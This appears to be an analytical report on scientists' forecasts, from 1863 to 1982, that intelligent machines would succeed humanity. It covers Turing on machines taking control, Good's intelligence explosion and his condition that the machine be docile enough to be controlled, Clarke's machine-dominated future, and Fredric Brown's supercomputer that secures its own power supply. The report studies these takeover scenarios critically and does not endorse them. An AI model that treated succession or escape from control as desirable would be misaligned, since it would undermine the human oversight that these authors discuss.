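# Scientists' forecasts before 2000 that machines would succeed humanity

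## What the forecasts claimed, and how to tell a prediction from an endorsement

Between the 1950s and the 1990s, a number of well-known scientists predicted, in print or in interviews, that thinking machines would one day succeed humanity. In this report, succession means that machines replace humans as the most capable or dominant form of intelligence on Earth, whether or not humans survive. Some of the forecasters gave dates. Some described the machines as a new species, others as children, and others as what people themselves would become. They also differed on whether they welcomed succession, and often did not make their views clear.

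In *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, a 1978 essay for Time, the astronomer Robert Jastrow, director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, expected computers to become a form of life and later to overtake their makers. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist at MIT, talked to Pamela McCorduck about machines far cleverer than people, and she quoted him in *Machines Who Think* (1979, enlarged in 2004), a history of artificial intelligence drawn from interviews. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, gave a qualified yes to the title question of his 1994 Scientific American article, *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*

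None of these men became known mainly for building robots, though Minsky comes close, since the magazine's note on him introduced him as a pioneer in both artificial intelligence and robotics. He took the phrase "mind children", meaning intelligent machines seen as humanity's offspring, from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec likened such machines to newborns that need a parent's care until they outgrow the parent.

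### Silicon and carbon

Much of this writing contrasts "silicon" with "carbon". Chains and clusters of carbon atoms form the skeleton of every biological molecule on Earth, so "carbon-based" came to describe ordinary living things. Silicon is carbon's closest chemical relative and can also form four bonds. The German astrophysicist Julius Scheiner suggested in 1891 that life might use it instead. Petkowski, Bains and Seager (2020) reviewed the chemistry in detail in *On the Potential of Silicon as a Building Block for Life* and found no environment in which life built mainly on silicon is plausible. In water, for instance, silicon compounds tend to end up as silica, the main ingredient of most sand.

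That finding does not affect the forecasts of succession, because the forecasters had computer chips in mind. A chip needs a solid that engineers can pattern into circuits, and silicon can serve as one without behaving like carbon. Jastrow mixed the two ideas in a 1978 Penthouse interview, excerpted by the website Afflictor in *I Say That Computers, As We Call Them, Are A Newly Emerging Form Of Life*. He mentioned silicon's likeness to carbon, and then the sturdy, metal-like structure that would make a silicon brain very hard to damage and let it grow to any size. His argument depends only on the sturdiness and the size.

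The astronomer Carl Sagan, who doubted that life could use another chemistry, had called himself a "carbon chauvinist". In Time, Jastrow applied a version of the label to anyone who assumed that humanity's successor must be flesh and blood. The label is a charge of narrow imagination about what is *likely*. It sounds like a moral reproach, but it leaves open whether a silicon successor would be any better than a carbon one.

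### Prediction, approval, recommendation, resignation

For a neutral example, suppose a linguist says, "This language will die out within a century." That is a prediction, perhaps based on a census showing how few children speak the language at home, and we can't tell from it whether she minds.

If she adds "and its speakers will gain more than they lose", she approves of the outcome. If she adds "so the schools should stop teaching in it", she is recommending that somebody help it along. If she says instead "it's a terrible loss, and nothing anyone does will stop it", she is resigned to it. She could base any of these statements on the same census figures.

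A prediction is a statement that machines will, or probably will, succeed humanity. Approval is a statement that this would be good, or at least better than the alternatives. A recommendation is a statement that people should bring it about or help it along. Endorsement covers approval, recommendation or both. Resignation means expecting succession while disliking it and thinking it unavoidable. Someone who thinks succession unavoidable but doesn't dislike it is only making a confident prediction, while someone who dislikes the prospect but thinks people can still prevent it is giving a warning.

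A person can hold one of these attitudes without the others. The linguist may predict the language's death and spend her career trying to save it. She may also urge people to record the grammar while speakers remain, which prepares for the language's death without hastening it. Similar advice about machine succession is easy to mistake for a recommendation that it happen. Fredkin's advice to McCorduck, that people should go on working on artificial intelligence but with more care for everyone's safety, could be misread in this way.

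Much of the forecasters' imagery comes from evolution, which makes it very easy to slip from predicting an outcome to approving of it. The philosopher G. E. Moore analyzed this slip in *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), decades before anyone made it about computers. His main example was Herbert Spencer, who regularly used "more evolved" as if it meant "higher". Spencer argued at length that certain kinds of conduct were more evolved, then claimed to have shown that they were ethically better. Moore replied that Darwin's theory explains only why some creatures survive and others die out, so "the fittest" means only the fittest to survive. If the Earth cooled, the same theory would explain equally well how a species that people think far beneath them came to outlive them.

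Moore allowed that evolution might have been an improvement, but he argued that anyone who thinks so is making a separate ethical judgment and must defend it separately. Even a change that is progress on the whole can be a loss in particular respects. The same reasoning applies to machines if "more intelligent" replaces Spencer's "more evolved". Showing that machines come next in a series, or that they outthink everything before them, does not settle whether their arrival is good.

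The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who reviewed Jastrow's book *The Enchanted Loom* for The New York Review of Books in 1982, criticized an earlier step in the reasoning. Jastrow had read the history of life as a steady climb toward intelligence and inferred that something more intelligent than humans would follow. Gould denied that there had been a steady climb, and added that even a real one would guarantee nothing about machines, since computers do not breed and natural selection does not govern industry. An argument from evolution to the goodness of succession therefore has two gaps. Gould criticized the step from the past trend to the forecast, and Moore's objection applies to the step from the forecast to the judgment that succession would be good. One can reject the argument without rejecting the forecast, and Gould himself thought that Jastrow might well be right, in outline, about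 computers.

### Successors of different kinds

The language example also helps clear up confusion about what is supposed to succeed what. A language can vanish because its speakers' grandchildren grow up speaking a neighboring language, as happened with Cornish. It can also change into new languages, as Latin changed into French, Spanish and Italian by steps too small for anyone to notice. And two languages can coexist for centuries among bilingual speakers.

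Jastrow's new species in Time resembles the neighbor's language because it arises out of human work but is distinct from humans. Minsky's forecast is closer to the Latin case. People would replace worn-out parts of the body, then parts of the brain, until nothing biological was left, and in doing so, Minsky wrote, "we'll be making ourselves into machines." Mind transfer, moving or copying a person's mind from the brain into a machine, would achieve this in one step.

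John Kemeny, a pioneer of computing and the president of Dartmouth College, foresaw a symbiosis, a lasting partnership in which humans and machines depend on each other. As Jastrow reported the idea in Time, people would supply the computer with electricity and spare parts and see to its reproduction, and the computer would look after people's social and economic needs. Jastrow himself expected the partnership to be short. A symbiosis counts as succession only if the machines dominate it, for example by doing all the serious thinking while people merely maintain them.

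The line between a distinct machine and a transformed human is not always clear. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) described robots that reason as well as people and said that, "depending on your point of view", humanity will have either produced a worthy successor or turned itself into something new. The machines are the same in both accounts, which differ only in whether the machines count as "us". Minsky went further and said that he saw little sense in talking of "us" and "them" at all. His forecast is therefore hard to classify, because if the machines of the future are us, nobody has been replaced. He may not have been justified in dropping the distinction in every case, since his article also discusses brains that people would build from scratch, with no human original.

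### Surpassed, or extinct?

Being surpassed and dying out are different outcomes, and one can happen without the other. Garry Kasparov kept playing chess after a machine beat him when he was world champion, and McCorduck notes that he credits chess programs with improving his game. Gould observed in The New York Review of Books that insects and gut bacteria have thrived alongside far more intelligent animals, and he expected insects to outlive people. He was making a different argument against Jastrow, but the example applies here too. Moravec pictured robots surpassing people in every ability by around the middle of the twenty-first century, with people still having the vote and living in comfortable retirement on the earnings of robot industries.

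Interviewers do not always separate prediction from endorsement, which makes the answers harder to interpret. In Afflictor's excerpts from a Penthouse interview, the magazine asked Jastrow whether humans would die out like the dodo, and he answered that a symbiosis might come about. The next question in the excerpts was whether the computer beings would triumph in the end, and he said yes, in the sense that mammals triumphed over dinosaurs. The comparison makes it unclear what he expected to happen to people, because the dinosaurs died out and he had earlier suggested a symbiosis.

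Someone's reasons for approving of one outcome may not apply to a similar one. Minsky's article begins with the wish for longer life and greater wisdom. Those would benefit the people who make the change, but nobody would receive those benefits in a world of separate machines with no people. The benefits Kemeny describes go to humans whom the computer serves, and they end when the service ends. Somebody who values intelligence or understanding wherever it occurs would have a reason to welcome even a wholly distinct successor, but could still think this didn't justify human extinction. So "he was in favor of machines taking over" is hardly ever an adequate summary, because it doesn't specify which machines he favored or what would happen to everyone else.

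### What to ask of each statement

A single text often contains several forecasts. In his Time essay, Jastrow predicts that silicon intelligence will begin to match the human brain in the 1990s. On the second page, he says that the history of life suggests the new species will take about a million years to evolve. Only the claim about the 1990s is near enough to check against events.

Jastrow was surer of some forecasts than others, and a summary that turns them all into "will" changes what he said. He wrote without hedging that the partnership between people and computers "will not last very long", but that the new intelligent life was only "more likely" to be silicon. In the Penthouse interview, he said the symbiosis "may" exist.

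A rough way to check whether a word expresses a value judgment is to replace it with a neutral one and see whether any meaning is lost. Jastrow said that a billion years ago the "highest form of life" on Earth was a worm. "Most complex" would have worked as well there, so "highest" was presumably not meant as praise. He also told Penthouse that the machines' triumph would be "the next stage of perfection", and shortening that to "the next stage" does remove praise.

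Family and property words need more care. An heir inherits by right, usually from someone who wished it, so calling machines humanity's heirs suggests that the handover is proper, while "usurp" suggests theft. Moravec's 1988 book uses both kinds of language in one sentence, which has humanity "usurped by its own artificial progeny". A single loaded word is therefore weak evidence, and showing approval takes several with the same implication, or a stated reason.

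A forecast may be an endorsement if it tells people to act, usually with words like "should", "must" or "our job is". A reader also needs to work out what the action is. Jastrow closed his essay in *Time* by asking readers not to be surprised or disappointed if a message from the stars came from something like the robot in *Star Wars*. He was advising them how to feel, not recommending an action. Minsky's last sentence begins "Our job is to see", which is much closer to a recommendation, but readers need the rest of the article to understand what the job is.

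*Are these the speaker's own words?* Jastrow wrote and signed his essay, and Minsky his article, but someone else may have added words even to these. In the magazine, a line beneath the title answers Minsky's question with "Yes", and editors commonly write such lines. McCorduck reported Fredkin's remarks. She taped her interviews, and Carnegie Mellon University keeps the tapes and transcripts, so there is good reason to trust the wording. But the remarks were spoken in conversation, and McCorduck herself described the scientists' explanations as "spontaneous, provisional".

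The difference between what Minsky said and what he wrote may be especially large. *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, by the science journalist John Horgan, recounts that before Horgan interviewed Minsky in May 1993, a former associate warned him of Minsky's taste for outrageous remarks and advised him to ask whether Minsky meant them: "if he doesn't say it three times you shouldn't use it." The 1994 article passes a stricter test, since Minsky first tried its ideas out on several audiences, then wrote it himself, and later released a version with minor revisions.

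## Turing, Good, Clarke and other early forecasts, 1951 to 1968

Samuel Butler forecast that machines would succeed humanity some eighty years before electronic computers existed, though at least half in jest. He was a young Englishman living in New Zealand and had not yet become a novelist. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on nineteenth-century ideas about evolving machines, he got hold of *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived. *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that a Christchurch newspaper printed in June 1863 under the name "Cellarius", treated machines as a new kingdom of life, with usefulness to people taking the place of natural selection. Butler asked what creature would rule the Earth after humans and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He wrote that machines would keep people as people keep horses and dogs. People would be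 kindly treated and probably better off than before, because the machines would need them for repairs and to help them reproduce. Near the end, however, he demanded war to the death against every machine. He could not sincerely have meant all of this, since the letter predicts the succession, partly approves of it and recommends preventing it. Butler reworked the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), which Alan Turing read in his teens.

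### Turing on machines that take control

Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936, mentioned *Erewhon* in a talk around 1951, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory". He asked his listeners to assume, for the sake of argument, that people could build intelligent machines, and to consider the consequences.

The assumption rested on Turing's work on machines that learn. In a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, he addressed the standard objection that a computer can do only what its programmers tell it to do. He agreed that people had so far treated computers as slaves, giving them only jobs that somebody had already thought out in detail, but asked whether they always had to. In a 1950 paper, he proposed instead building a simple "child machine" and educating it. He compared this process to evolution, with the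 machine's structure as heredity, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution because the experimenter could use intelligence to pick out the good changes.

In the 1951 talk, Turing thought it probable that once machines began to learn by this method, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He said they wouldn't die, which presumably mattered because they would keep what they had learned, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel.

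Turing concluded too quickly that machines would take control. Greater intelligence does not by itself put anyone in charge, and his only support for that step was a reference to a satire. In his other talk of that year, *Can digital computers think?* (1951), given for the BBC, he allowed that machines might surpass people without ruling them. He imagined people keeping the machines subservient by turning off the power at well-chosen moments, but said that humans would still feel "greatly humbled" as a species.

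Turing also gave a rough date. He said that people might in theory be overtaken by the pig or the rat, but that nobody worries about this because it would take millions of years. He thought the danger from machines was much closer, and that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium. A range of a thousand years commits him to very little, though he evidently meant it to sound near.

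Readers have disagreed about how seriously Turing meant these forecasts. His talks are full of dry jokes, mostly at the expense of intellectuals. He expected great opposition from those who were afraid of losing their jobs, and joked that they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. In a 1948 report, he had already remarked that intellectual people were as unwilling as anyone to admit that humanity could have rivals, since "they have more to lose". Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, dismissed the passages about machines taking control as "comic-strip stuff". The philosopher Diane Proudfoot read the tone as gentle mockery with a serious point, and thought Turing seemed almost to welcome a lesson in humility for the human race.

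Proudfoot may be right about the humility, but enjoying the thought of proud people being humbled doesn't mean wanting machines in control. Turing called the prospect a danger and a proper cause of anxiety, and he never said in these talks that a world under the machines would be a better one. He did favor trying to build thinking machines. He told his BBC listeners that he hoped nobody would put much effort into giving machines a human shape, which he thought would be as unpleasant as artificial flowers, but he put attempts to build a thinking machine in a different category. It's odd that he could support this research so calmly given what he expected, but he didn't recommend that machines take over. He predicted that they would if thinking machines were possible at all.

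### Licklider's concession

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who had moved into computing, granted Turing's conclusion in passing and then turned to how people and computers could depend on each other. He took his title from the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The insect's larva feeds inside the tree, the tree cannot reproduce without the insect, and the two thrive together. Licklider wanted a similar relationship between people and computers.

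His reasons were mundane. In the spring and summer of 1957, he tracked his working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. He searched for information, plotted graphs, and converted other people's figures into comparable form. He once spent several hours on calculations to make the results of six experiments on how well people understand speech over noise comparable, and then saw what they showed in a few seconds. He thought a computer could take over this preparation while people set the goals, framed the hypotheses and judged the results.

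Near the start of "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960), J. C. R. Licklider wrote that symbiosis was probably not the final arrangement, because machines might in due course outdo the human brain at most of what people then considered its exclusive business. He pointed to a program by Herbert Gelernter that proved theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students and made similar mistakes. Other programs already rivaled people in narrow areas, he added, and newer work might loosen the limits. He therefore granted that machines alone would do the leading thinking in the distant future, and said he did so to avoid an argument with "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence". The word "other" means that Licklider counted himself among the enthusiasts, so the concession doesn't seem to have gone against his own beliefs.

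Licklider was interested in the years before machines could think on their own, when people and computers would work as partners. A study group working on the Air Force's research problems had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it. But he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500", which puts the end of the partnership anywhere between 1975 and 2465. However long those years lasted, he expected them to be intellectually the most creative and exciting in human history.

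All of Licklider's enthusiasm is for the partnership, and so is his recommendation, since he said that he hoped the paper would foster its development. About the period after it, he made a hedged prediction and no judgment. (If the partnership years are to be the best in history, one might infer that he expected the later ones to be duller, at least for human minds, but he didn't say so.)

Licklider's partnership is not a form of succession either, because he gave people the leading role and machines the clerical one. In the symbiosis that Kemeny later described, by contrast, people keep the computer supplied with power and spare parts. Licklider knew that the roles could be reversed, with the remaining human operators doing whatever the engineers had failed to automate, but he denied that this was symbiosis. The only hint that the roles might shift within his partnership is his remark that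 people would set the goals and supply the motivation "at least in the early years".

### Good's intelligence explosion

Licklider conceded that machines would get ahead, and the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on German naval codes during the war, tried to show why. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a research lecture for IBM, already argued that once people have designed a good enough machine, they can set it to designing a better one, and at that point "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". Good expected the machines to take over all the problems of science and technology, so that nobody would need to work. Whether this led to a utopia or the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Muehlhauser (2012), in a chronology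 of early writing on the risks of AI, lists this as an early statement of the need for human-friendly goals.

The better-known version is in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which grew out of talks he had given in 1962 and 1963. The blog flyingpenguin, in *Good 1964*, reproduces the key paragraph whole. Taken apart, the argument goes like this:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
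2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

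The second step is clever because it relies on only one skill. A machine that surpassed people only at designing machines would be enough to start the process. The third and fourth steps are less secure than they look. If the first machine is a better designer than any human, it can presumably build another as good as itself, but a further improvement might be so much harder that its extra skill isn't enough.

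Even if each machine improves on the last, the gains might shrink. If the second machine is 10 points better than the first on some imaginary scale of ability, and each later gain is half the one before, no machine in the series will ever be more than 20 points better than the first. If each gain is instead 20% larger than the one before, there is no such limit. An explosion requires something like the second pattern, and Good's paragraph contains no reason to expect it, apart from a citation of three earlier works.

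This objection does little to weaken the forecast of succession. The first ultraintelligent machine is by definition already far ahead of every human, so if somebody builds it, machines become the most capable form of intelligence on Earth, with or without an explosion. An explosion only affects how much further ahead they get, and how quickly. The forecast therefore depends mainly on whether people can build that first machine. Good judged it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would exist within the twentieth century, in a sentence from the same paper reprinted on the website organism.earth in *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. He was a statistician who used probabilities to express degrees of belief, so the phrase can fairly be read as a chance of more than one half.

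Unlike Turing and Licklider, Good recommended building an ultraintelligent machine, and did so as directly as anyone in the period. He opens his 1965 paper by saying that the survival of man depends on the early construction of one. The benefit he claimed depended on the machine being docile, and he wanted people to own it and stay in charge of it. On the broad definition of succession, which counts machines that are merely more capable than people, he was recommending succession in ability, but he was not recommending that machines replace or govern people.

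Good had mentioned extermination in 1959, yet by 1965 he was in a hurry to build the machine. The two positions are consistent if he thought that humanity's chances without it were very poor. Suppose that a docile machine guarantees survival and any other kind ends it. Building the machine is then the better bet whenever the chance that it will be docile is higher than the chance of surviving without it. Someone who believes literally that survival "depends on" the machine puts the chance of surviving without it at zero, and will favor building it even if it is unlikely to be docile. A reader who thinks that humanity would probably survive on its own should want good evidence of docility first. In his opening sentence, Good asserts that humanity's situation was desperate, and the dispute with him is largely about how desperate it was.

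The docility condition poses a difficulty because the machine is supposed to tell people how to keep it under control, so they need its cooperation before they can compel it. Good found it curious that people so seldom raised the point outside science fiction, and added that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously.

Some quotations leave out Good's condition. The organism.earth page, for example, ends the sentence at "ever make" without marking the omission. Good is partly to blame, since he repeated the phrase about the last invention in his own dated forecast and left the condition out. Without it, the sentence reads as a cheerful announcement that human inventors will no longer be needed, and a reader who knew only that version could easily think Good was glad to let machines take over. People kept quoting the paragraph long afterward, including Vernor Vinge in *The Coming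 Technological Singularity* (1993).

### Clarke's coexistence

Arthur C. Clarke was among those who quoted Good's line about the last invention without its condition. Clarke had a degree in physics but worked as a science writer and novelist, drawing on the ideas of working scientists. His essay for Playboy, *The Mind of the Machine* (1968), combines Good's intelligence explosion with a fairly detailed picture of human life afterward, which Good, Licklider and Turing had barely discussed.

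Clarke thought the brain was a machine. Even if it wasn't, he argued, a device made of other materials could still match or beat it, just as airplanes fly better than birds. He quoted *Intelligence in the Universe* (1966), by Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway, which asserted that a general-purpose computer can think in every sense of the word as long as the definition of thinking is explicit. Clarke called that proviso the joker. He drew on the book only for what computers can do, not for who would end up dominant on Earth. The book was mainly about life on other worlds, a subject Jastrow later used in his own case for silicon successors.

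Clarke took from Good the idea that machines would improve themselves in generations of perhaps a few months, but he was warier about where this would leave people. Good had written that building an ultraintelligent machine would be playing with fire, and that fire had once helped humans keep the other animals at bay. Clarke replied that this time "we may be the 'other animals'", and told his readers to look at what had happened to those animals. He also quoted Minsky, who doubted that people could always compete with machines and wondered whether people could keep some control over them, "assuming that we would want to". Clarke found the phrase ominous, and complained that hardly anyone who studied the social effects of computers had faced up to it.

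He expected that well before the late twenty-first century, the talents of even superior people would be as hard to sell as their muscle power, and that society would have to organize itself around full unemployment. He then asked how many humans would be best in a world run by machines, and observed that zero is one possible answer. His own guess was around a million, based partly on a remark by the astronomer Fred Hoyle, who saw no use in a world population too large for one person to meet in a lifetime.

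Those million or so people would live as nomads in self-contained mobile homes, on a planet that had largely returned to wilderness. The machines would have their own culture in the deep sea or in orbit, and the two societies would interact "continuously but lightly". Clarke presented this as one viable future for humanity once it was "no longer the dominant species". He described machines succeeding humanity without its extinction in plainer terms than any of the other early texts.

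Clarke saw no reason why this shouldn't last, at least for many centuries. He offered what he called a remote analogy, the Amish of Pennsylvania, who have rejected much of what surrounds them and still prosper inside a more complex society. But the Amish prosper because their neighbors leave them alone, and those neighbors are human beings with laws and some sympathy for people who want to farm in peace. The analogy doesn't show whether ultraintelligent machines would be as forbearing.

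Clarke thought that in the very long run the machines might leave for the galaxy and humans would run the solar system again, perhaps reluctantly. Alternatively, the future might resemble Fredric Brown's short story in which people ask a supercomputer whether there is a God. Once it has secured its own power supply, it answers that there is one now. Clarke ended by suggesting that perhaps humanity's role was not to worship God but "to create him", after which its work would be done and it would be time to play.

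That ending alone is weak evidence that Clarke was recommending succession. The word "role" suggests something one ought to fulfill, but he qualified the sentence with "may be" and put a joke on either side of it. His explicit advice would prepare people for succession without hastening it. He wanted the whole human race educated to the level of the average college graduate within fifty years, as the minimum for survival, and he wanted people to think about what they were for "while we still have some control over the rules".

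Clarke confidently predicted that humanity would lose its dominance, and he gave reasons for approving. He wrote that most people who ever lived had known only need, and that the machines' greatest virtue might be to force humanity to think about the purpose of its existence. He added that history would in one sense come to an end, and that people might be thankful for it. All these benefits go to humans who are still alive to enjoy them. Clarke approved of a future in which people survive and have leisure, and he did not extend that approval in the essay to a world without them.

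### Alfvén's future historian

Two years before Clarke's essay, the Swedish plasma physicist Hannes Alfvén, who won the Nobel Prize in 1970, published *The Tale of the Big Computer* under the pseudonym Olof Johannesson. Alfvén (1966) presents the book as a history of the computer age by a writer of the distant future who has complete confidence in the machines. Looking back from the end of a long "symbiotic age", the narrator explains that computers began as useful tools, that people came to follow their advice and then something close to their commands, and that the machines "relieved mankind of the burden of thought itself". The narrator eagerly awaits an age of full computer dominance, which is about to begin.

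The funniest part is the natural history. The poets of this future hold that nature first tried to make computers directly out of minerals, found this too difficult, and took a detour through living things. In this account, nerves were a slow first attempt at wiring, and mammals outlasted the dinosaurs because they were closer to being computers. The true greatness of humans was that they alone could see that "the purpose of evolution was the computer". The narrator admits that a strict historian would want less talk of purpose, but continues to write in the same way.

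In *Man in the Universe*, Hoyle (1966) described evolution as a gradual shift from chemistry to electronics. In his account, the first electrical systems in animals guided teeth and claws toward prey, but they gradually came to dominate the body, until the human body existed largely to keep the brain supplied. He wrote that people who ask whether computers can think should consider that they are themselves computers, far more complicated than any yet built. He pointed out that the computer industry was two or three decades old, while evolution had had hundreds of millions of years. Hoyle used the comparison to make a point about human beings and drew no forecast from it.

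Alfvén's narrator continues the line and makes the error Moore had found in Spencer, of treating whatever comes later as higher. The error looks deliberate. Alfvén exaggerated the reasoning until it was absurd, with rocks straining to become computers, so he was more likely mocking the argument than making it.

The satire's second target is human government, and here the joke is harder to separate from the author's opinion. The narrator says that by the dawn of the computer age ordinary people had given up clubbing one another to death, while gangsters, politicians and soldiers had continued with much better equipment. The narrator also reports a "Sociological Complexity Theorem", which proves that no number of human brains can organize a modern society. Early weather forecasters could write down the right equations, but solving them by hand for three days ahead took more than three days.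 According to the theorem, governments have the same problem. By the time they have studied society, chosen a measure and carried it out, science and technology have changed the society, and the measure may do more harm than good, so only computers are fast enough to do the job.

The theorem is invented, but the argument for it isn't silly, and many readers in 1966 would have agreed about the politicians. A satire like this can in principle be an endorsement, since satirists sometimes put sincere proposals in a fool's mouth. But the narrator's approval is evidence only of what the narrator thinks. To attribute the same view to Alfvén, a reader would need some sign that he shared it, such as a case for computer rule that holds up without the joke.

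The theorem comes closest to providing one. Taken at face value, it would show that people govern badly and need computers to help them. It would not show that computers should be in charge, still less that the age after symbiosis will be a good one. The passages that celebrate computer dominance are the most obviously ironic. The book also describes an appalling disaster in the middle of the computer age, when society stops functioning, which an advertisement would be unlikely to include.

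Alfvén's tale can't really count as a prediction either, since a novelist who invents a future has not said that it will happen. The narrator endorses succession without reservation, but the tale is fair evidence only that Alfvén had a low opinion of politicians and noticed, earlier than most, how easily a story about evolution turns into praise for whatever is supposed to come next.

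## Robert Jastrow's silicon successor, 1978 to 1982

Twelve years after Alfvén's satire, Robert Jastrow told much the same story in earnest. He too described life as leading up to the computer, and expected the computer to advance beyond humanity. Jastrow, who ran a NASA institute and was writing for a mass-market magazine, backed the story with a growth rate and a date.

### The argument in Time

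Jastrow began his essay for Time by claiming that the best computers of 1978 could learn from experience, follow an argument and write pleasing poetry. Some, he wrote, could keep up a rather distracted conversation without the other person realizing that it was a machine. He expected computers to get better at imitating life until the line between original and copy blurred. He thought that in about fifteen years people would see the computer as an emergent form of life.

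Jastrow answered the objection that computers have no drives or emotions by saying that programmers can put a drive into a computer wherever one is useful, much as nature put drives into our ancestors to help them survive. His example was a pair of IBM computers that Arthur Samuel taught to play checkers. They practiced against each other and learned slowly. Samuel then made them look more moves ahead whenever they were losing, and they learned very quickly. One of them beat Samuel and later a champion who had not lost to a human in eight years.

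Jastrow described this as programming in "the will to win", though it was only a rule about how far to look ahead. The rule did for the machine roughly what motivation does for a person. That is enough for a forecast, since a machine that only behaves as if it wanted to win still wins. But whether the machine cares about anything might matter a great deal to whether its victory would be good.

Jastrow thought the human brain had a wiring defect that made it freeze up when too many streams of information reached it at once. He blamed this on the brain having evolved more than 100,000 years ago, when life was slower. Its gross size had not changed since, and although he accepted that its organization might have improved, a skull of fixed size can hold only so much wiring. By contrast, he saw no natural limit to the intelligence of computers.

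If intelligence grows with computing power, these premises are enough to show that computers will overtake people. Jastrow wanted to support the larger claim that a new species is due, so he turned to the past. He argued that since humans surpassed *Homo erectus*, something will arise out of humans and surpass them in turn. He added that since the human brain has stopped growing, the new species is more likely to be made of silicon than of flesh.

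The two arguments, one from engineering and one from evolution, fit together less well than they seem to. Every successor in the fossil record was the biological descendant of something earlier, so by that guide humanity's successor should be another primate. Jastrow excluded this by calling human evolution a nearly finished chapter. His evidence was that the brain had stayed the same size for 100,000 years, but that is poor evidence about the next million years, roughly the time he gave the new species to evolve. He could therefore exclude a biological successor only by arguing that machines would arrive first, which depends entirely on how fast computers improve.

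Jastrow also applied his forecast to other planets. Most planets, he wrote, are billions of years older than the Earth, so any life on them must have passed through this stage long ago. That adds no support to the forecast, since nobody had observed any such life. But television broadcasts had already passed about fifty stars like the sun, and he thought a reply would come in another 15 or 20 years. A message from a civilization of machines would have been evidence that silicon life tends to succeed carbon-based life, but silence would be much harder to interpret, since it might only mean that nobody lives nearby.

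### Two growth rates

Jastrow gave two different figures in the same year for how fast computers were improving. In Time, he said computer power had increased tenfold every eight years since 1946. In the Penthouse interview excerpted by Afflictor, he said computers had become ten times more capable every seven years since 1950. He didn't say in either place what he was measuring, and speed, memory and cost would all give different rates.

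At "tenfold in eight years", power grows by about 33% a year, since the eighth root of ten is about 1.33. It doubles about every 2.4 years, which is eight years multiplied by the base-ten logarithm of 2 (0.301). The same calculations for the interview's figure give growth of 39% a year and a doubling every 2.1 years.

| | Time essay | Penthouse interview |
|---|---|---|
| Stated rate | tenfold every 8 years from 1946 | tenfold every 7 years from 1950 |
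| Growth per year | 33% | 39% |
| Doubling time | 2.4 years | 2.1 years |
| Total growth by 1978 | 10,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| Growth from 1978 to 2000 | about 560-fold | about 1,390-fold |
| Total growth by 2000 | about 5.6 million-fold | about 13.9 million-fold |

The two rates give exactly the same total gain by 1978. Computers would have improved tenfold four times by then, whether every eight years from 1946 or every seven years from 1950. Jastrow also counted four generations of computers up to that time: vacuum tubes, transistors, simple integrated circuits and the new chips. He was probably assuming a tenfold gain per generation and spreading the gains over the years since the computer age began. If so, the rates differ only because he used two different dates for its start.

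The curves separate after 1978. By 2000 the faster one is ahead by a factor of about 2.5, but the slower one, growing at 33% a year, reaches that level just over three years later. A delay of three years hardly matters for a forecast about "the 1990s" or "the end of the twentieth century".

A more serious gap in the forecast is that Jastrow didn't say how far the computers of 1978 were behind the brain, and a growth rate gives a date only if that distance is known. He expected silicon to begin to match the brain in the sixth generation, two generations later. At tenfold growth per generation, his dates imply that the brain was about a hundred times as powerful as a leading computer of 1978. If the true figure had been a million, growth of tenfold every eight years would have put the match in 2026 instead of 1994.

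Because the growth is exponential, a ten-thousandfold error in estimating how far computers had to go moves the date by only 32 years. This doesn't help if the forecast measures growth in the wrong ability. A computer can become a million times faster at arithmetic without getting any better at, say, judging whether a witness is lying.

Jastrow half conceded this in the interview. He described the machines of 2000 as "quasi-human", with the mentality of a new Ph.D., very strong and very narrow and with no human wisdom. Human managers would work alongside them and provide the intuition. He therefore seems to have meant brute reasoning strength when he said that the curves of human and computer growth would cross, which makes his forecast for the 1990s narrower than it first looks. He still expected these machines to control and regulate the complicated affairs of twenty-first-century society,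 despite their lack of wisdom.

### Kemeny's symbiosis

Jastrow saw the partnership between managers and machines as an early form of the symbiosis that he credited to John Kemeny. Kemeny had discussed the idea in *Man and the Computer* (1972), which was based on a series of lectures, but two reviewers of the book described something more modest than Jastrow's version.

In Creative Computing's *Man and the Computer* (1976), Edgar Canty reported that Kemeny had asked whether the computer counts as a new species. Kemeny considered the characteristics of a species, including metabolism, reproduction, individuality and intelligence, and found that computers show them in a way. He then asked whether the new species was a symbiote or a parasite. He answered that this depended on whether people had enough understanding and foresight to make the relationship wholly beneficial to them. He wanted a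 federally subsidized private agency to develop computer systems for the public and take the lead in guiding the "symbiotic evolution".

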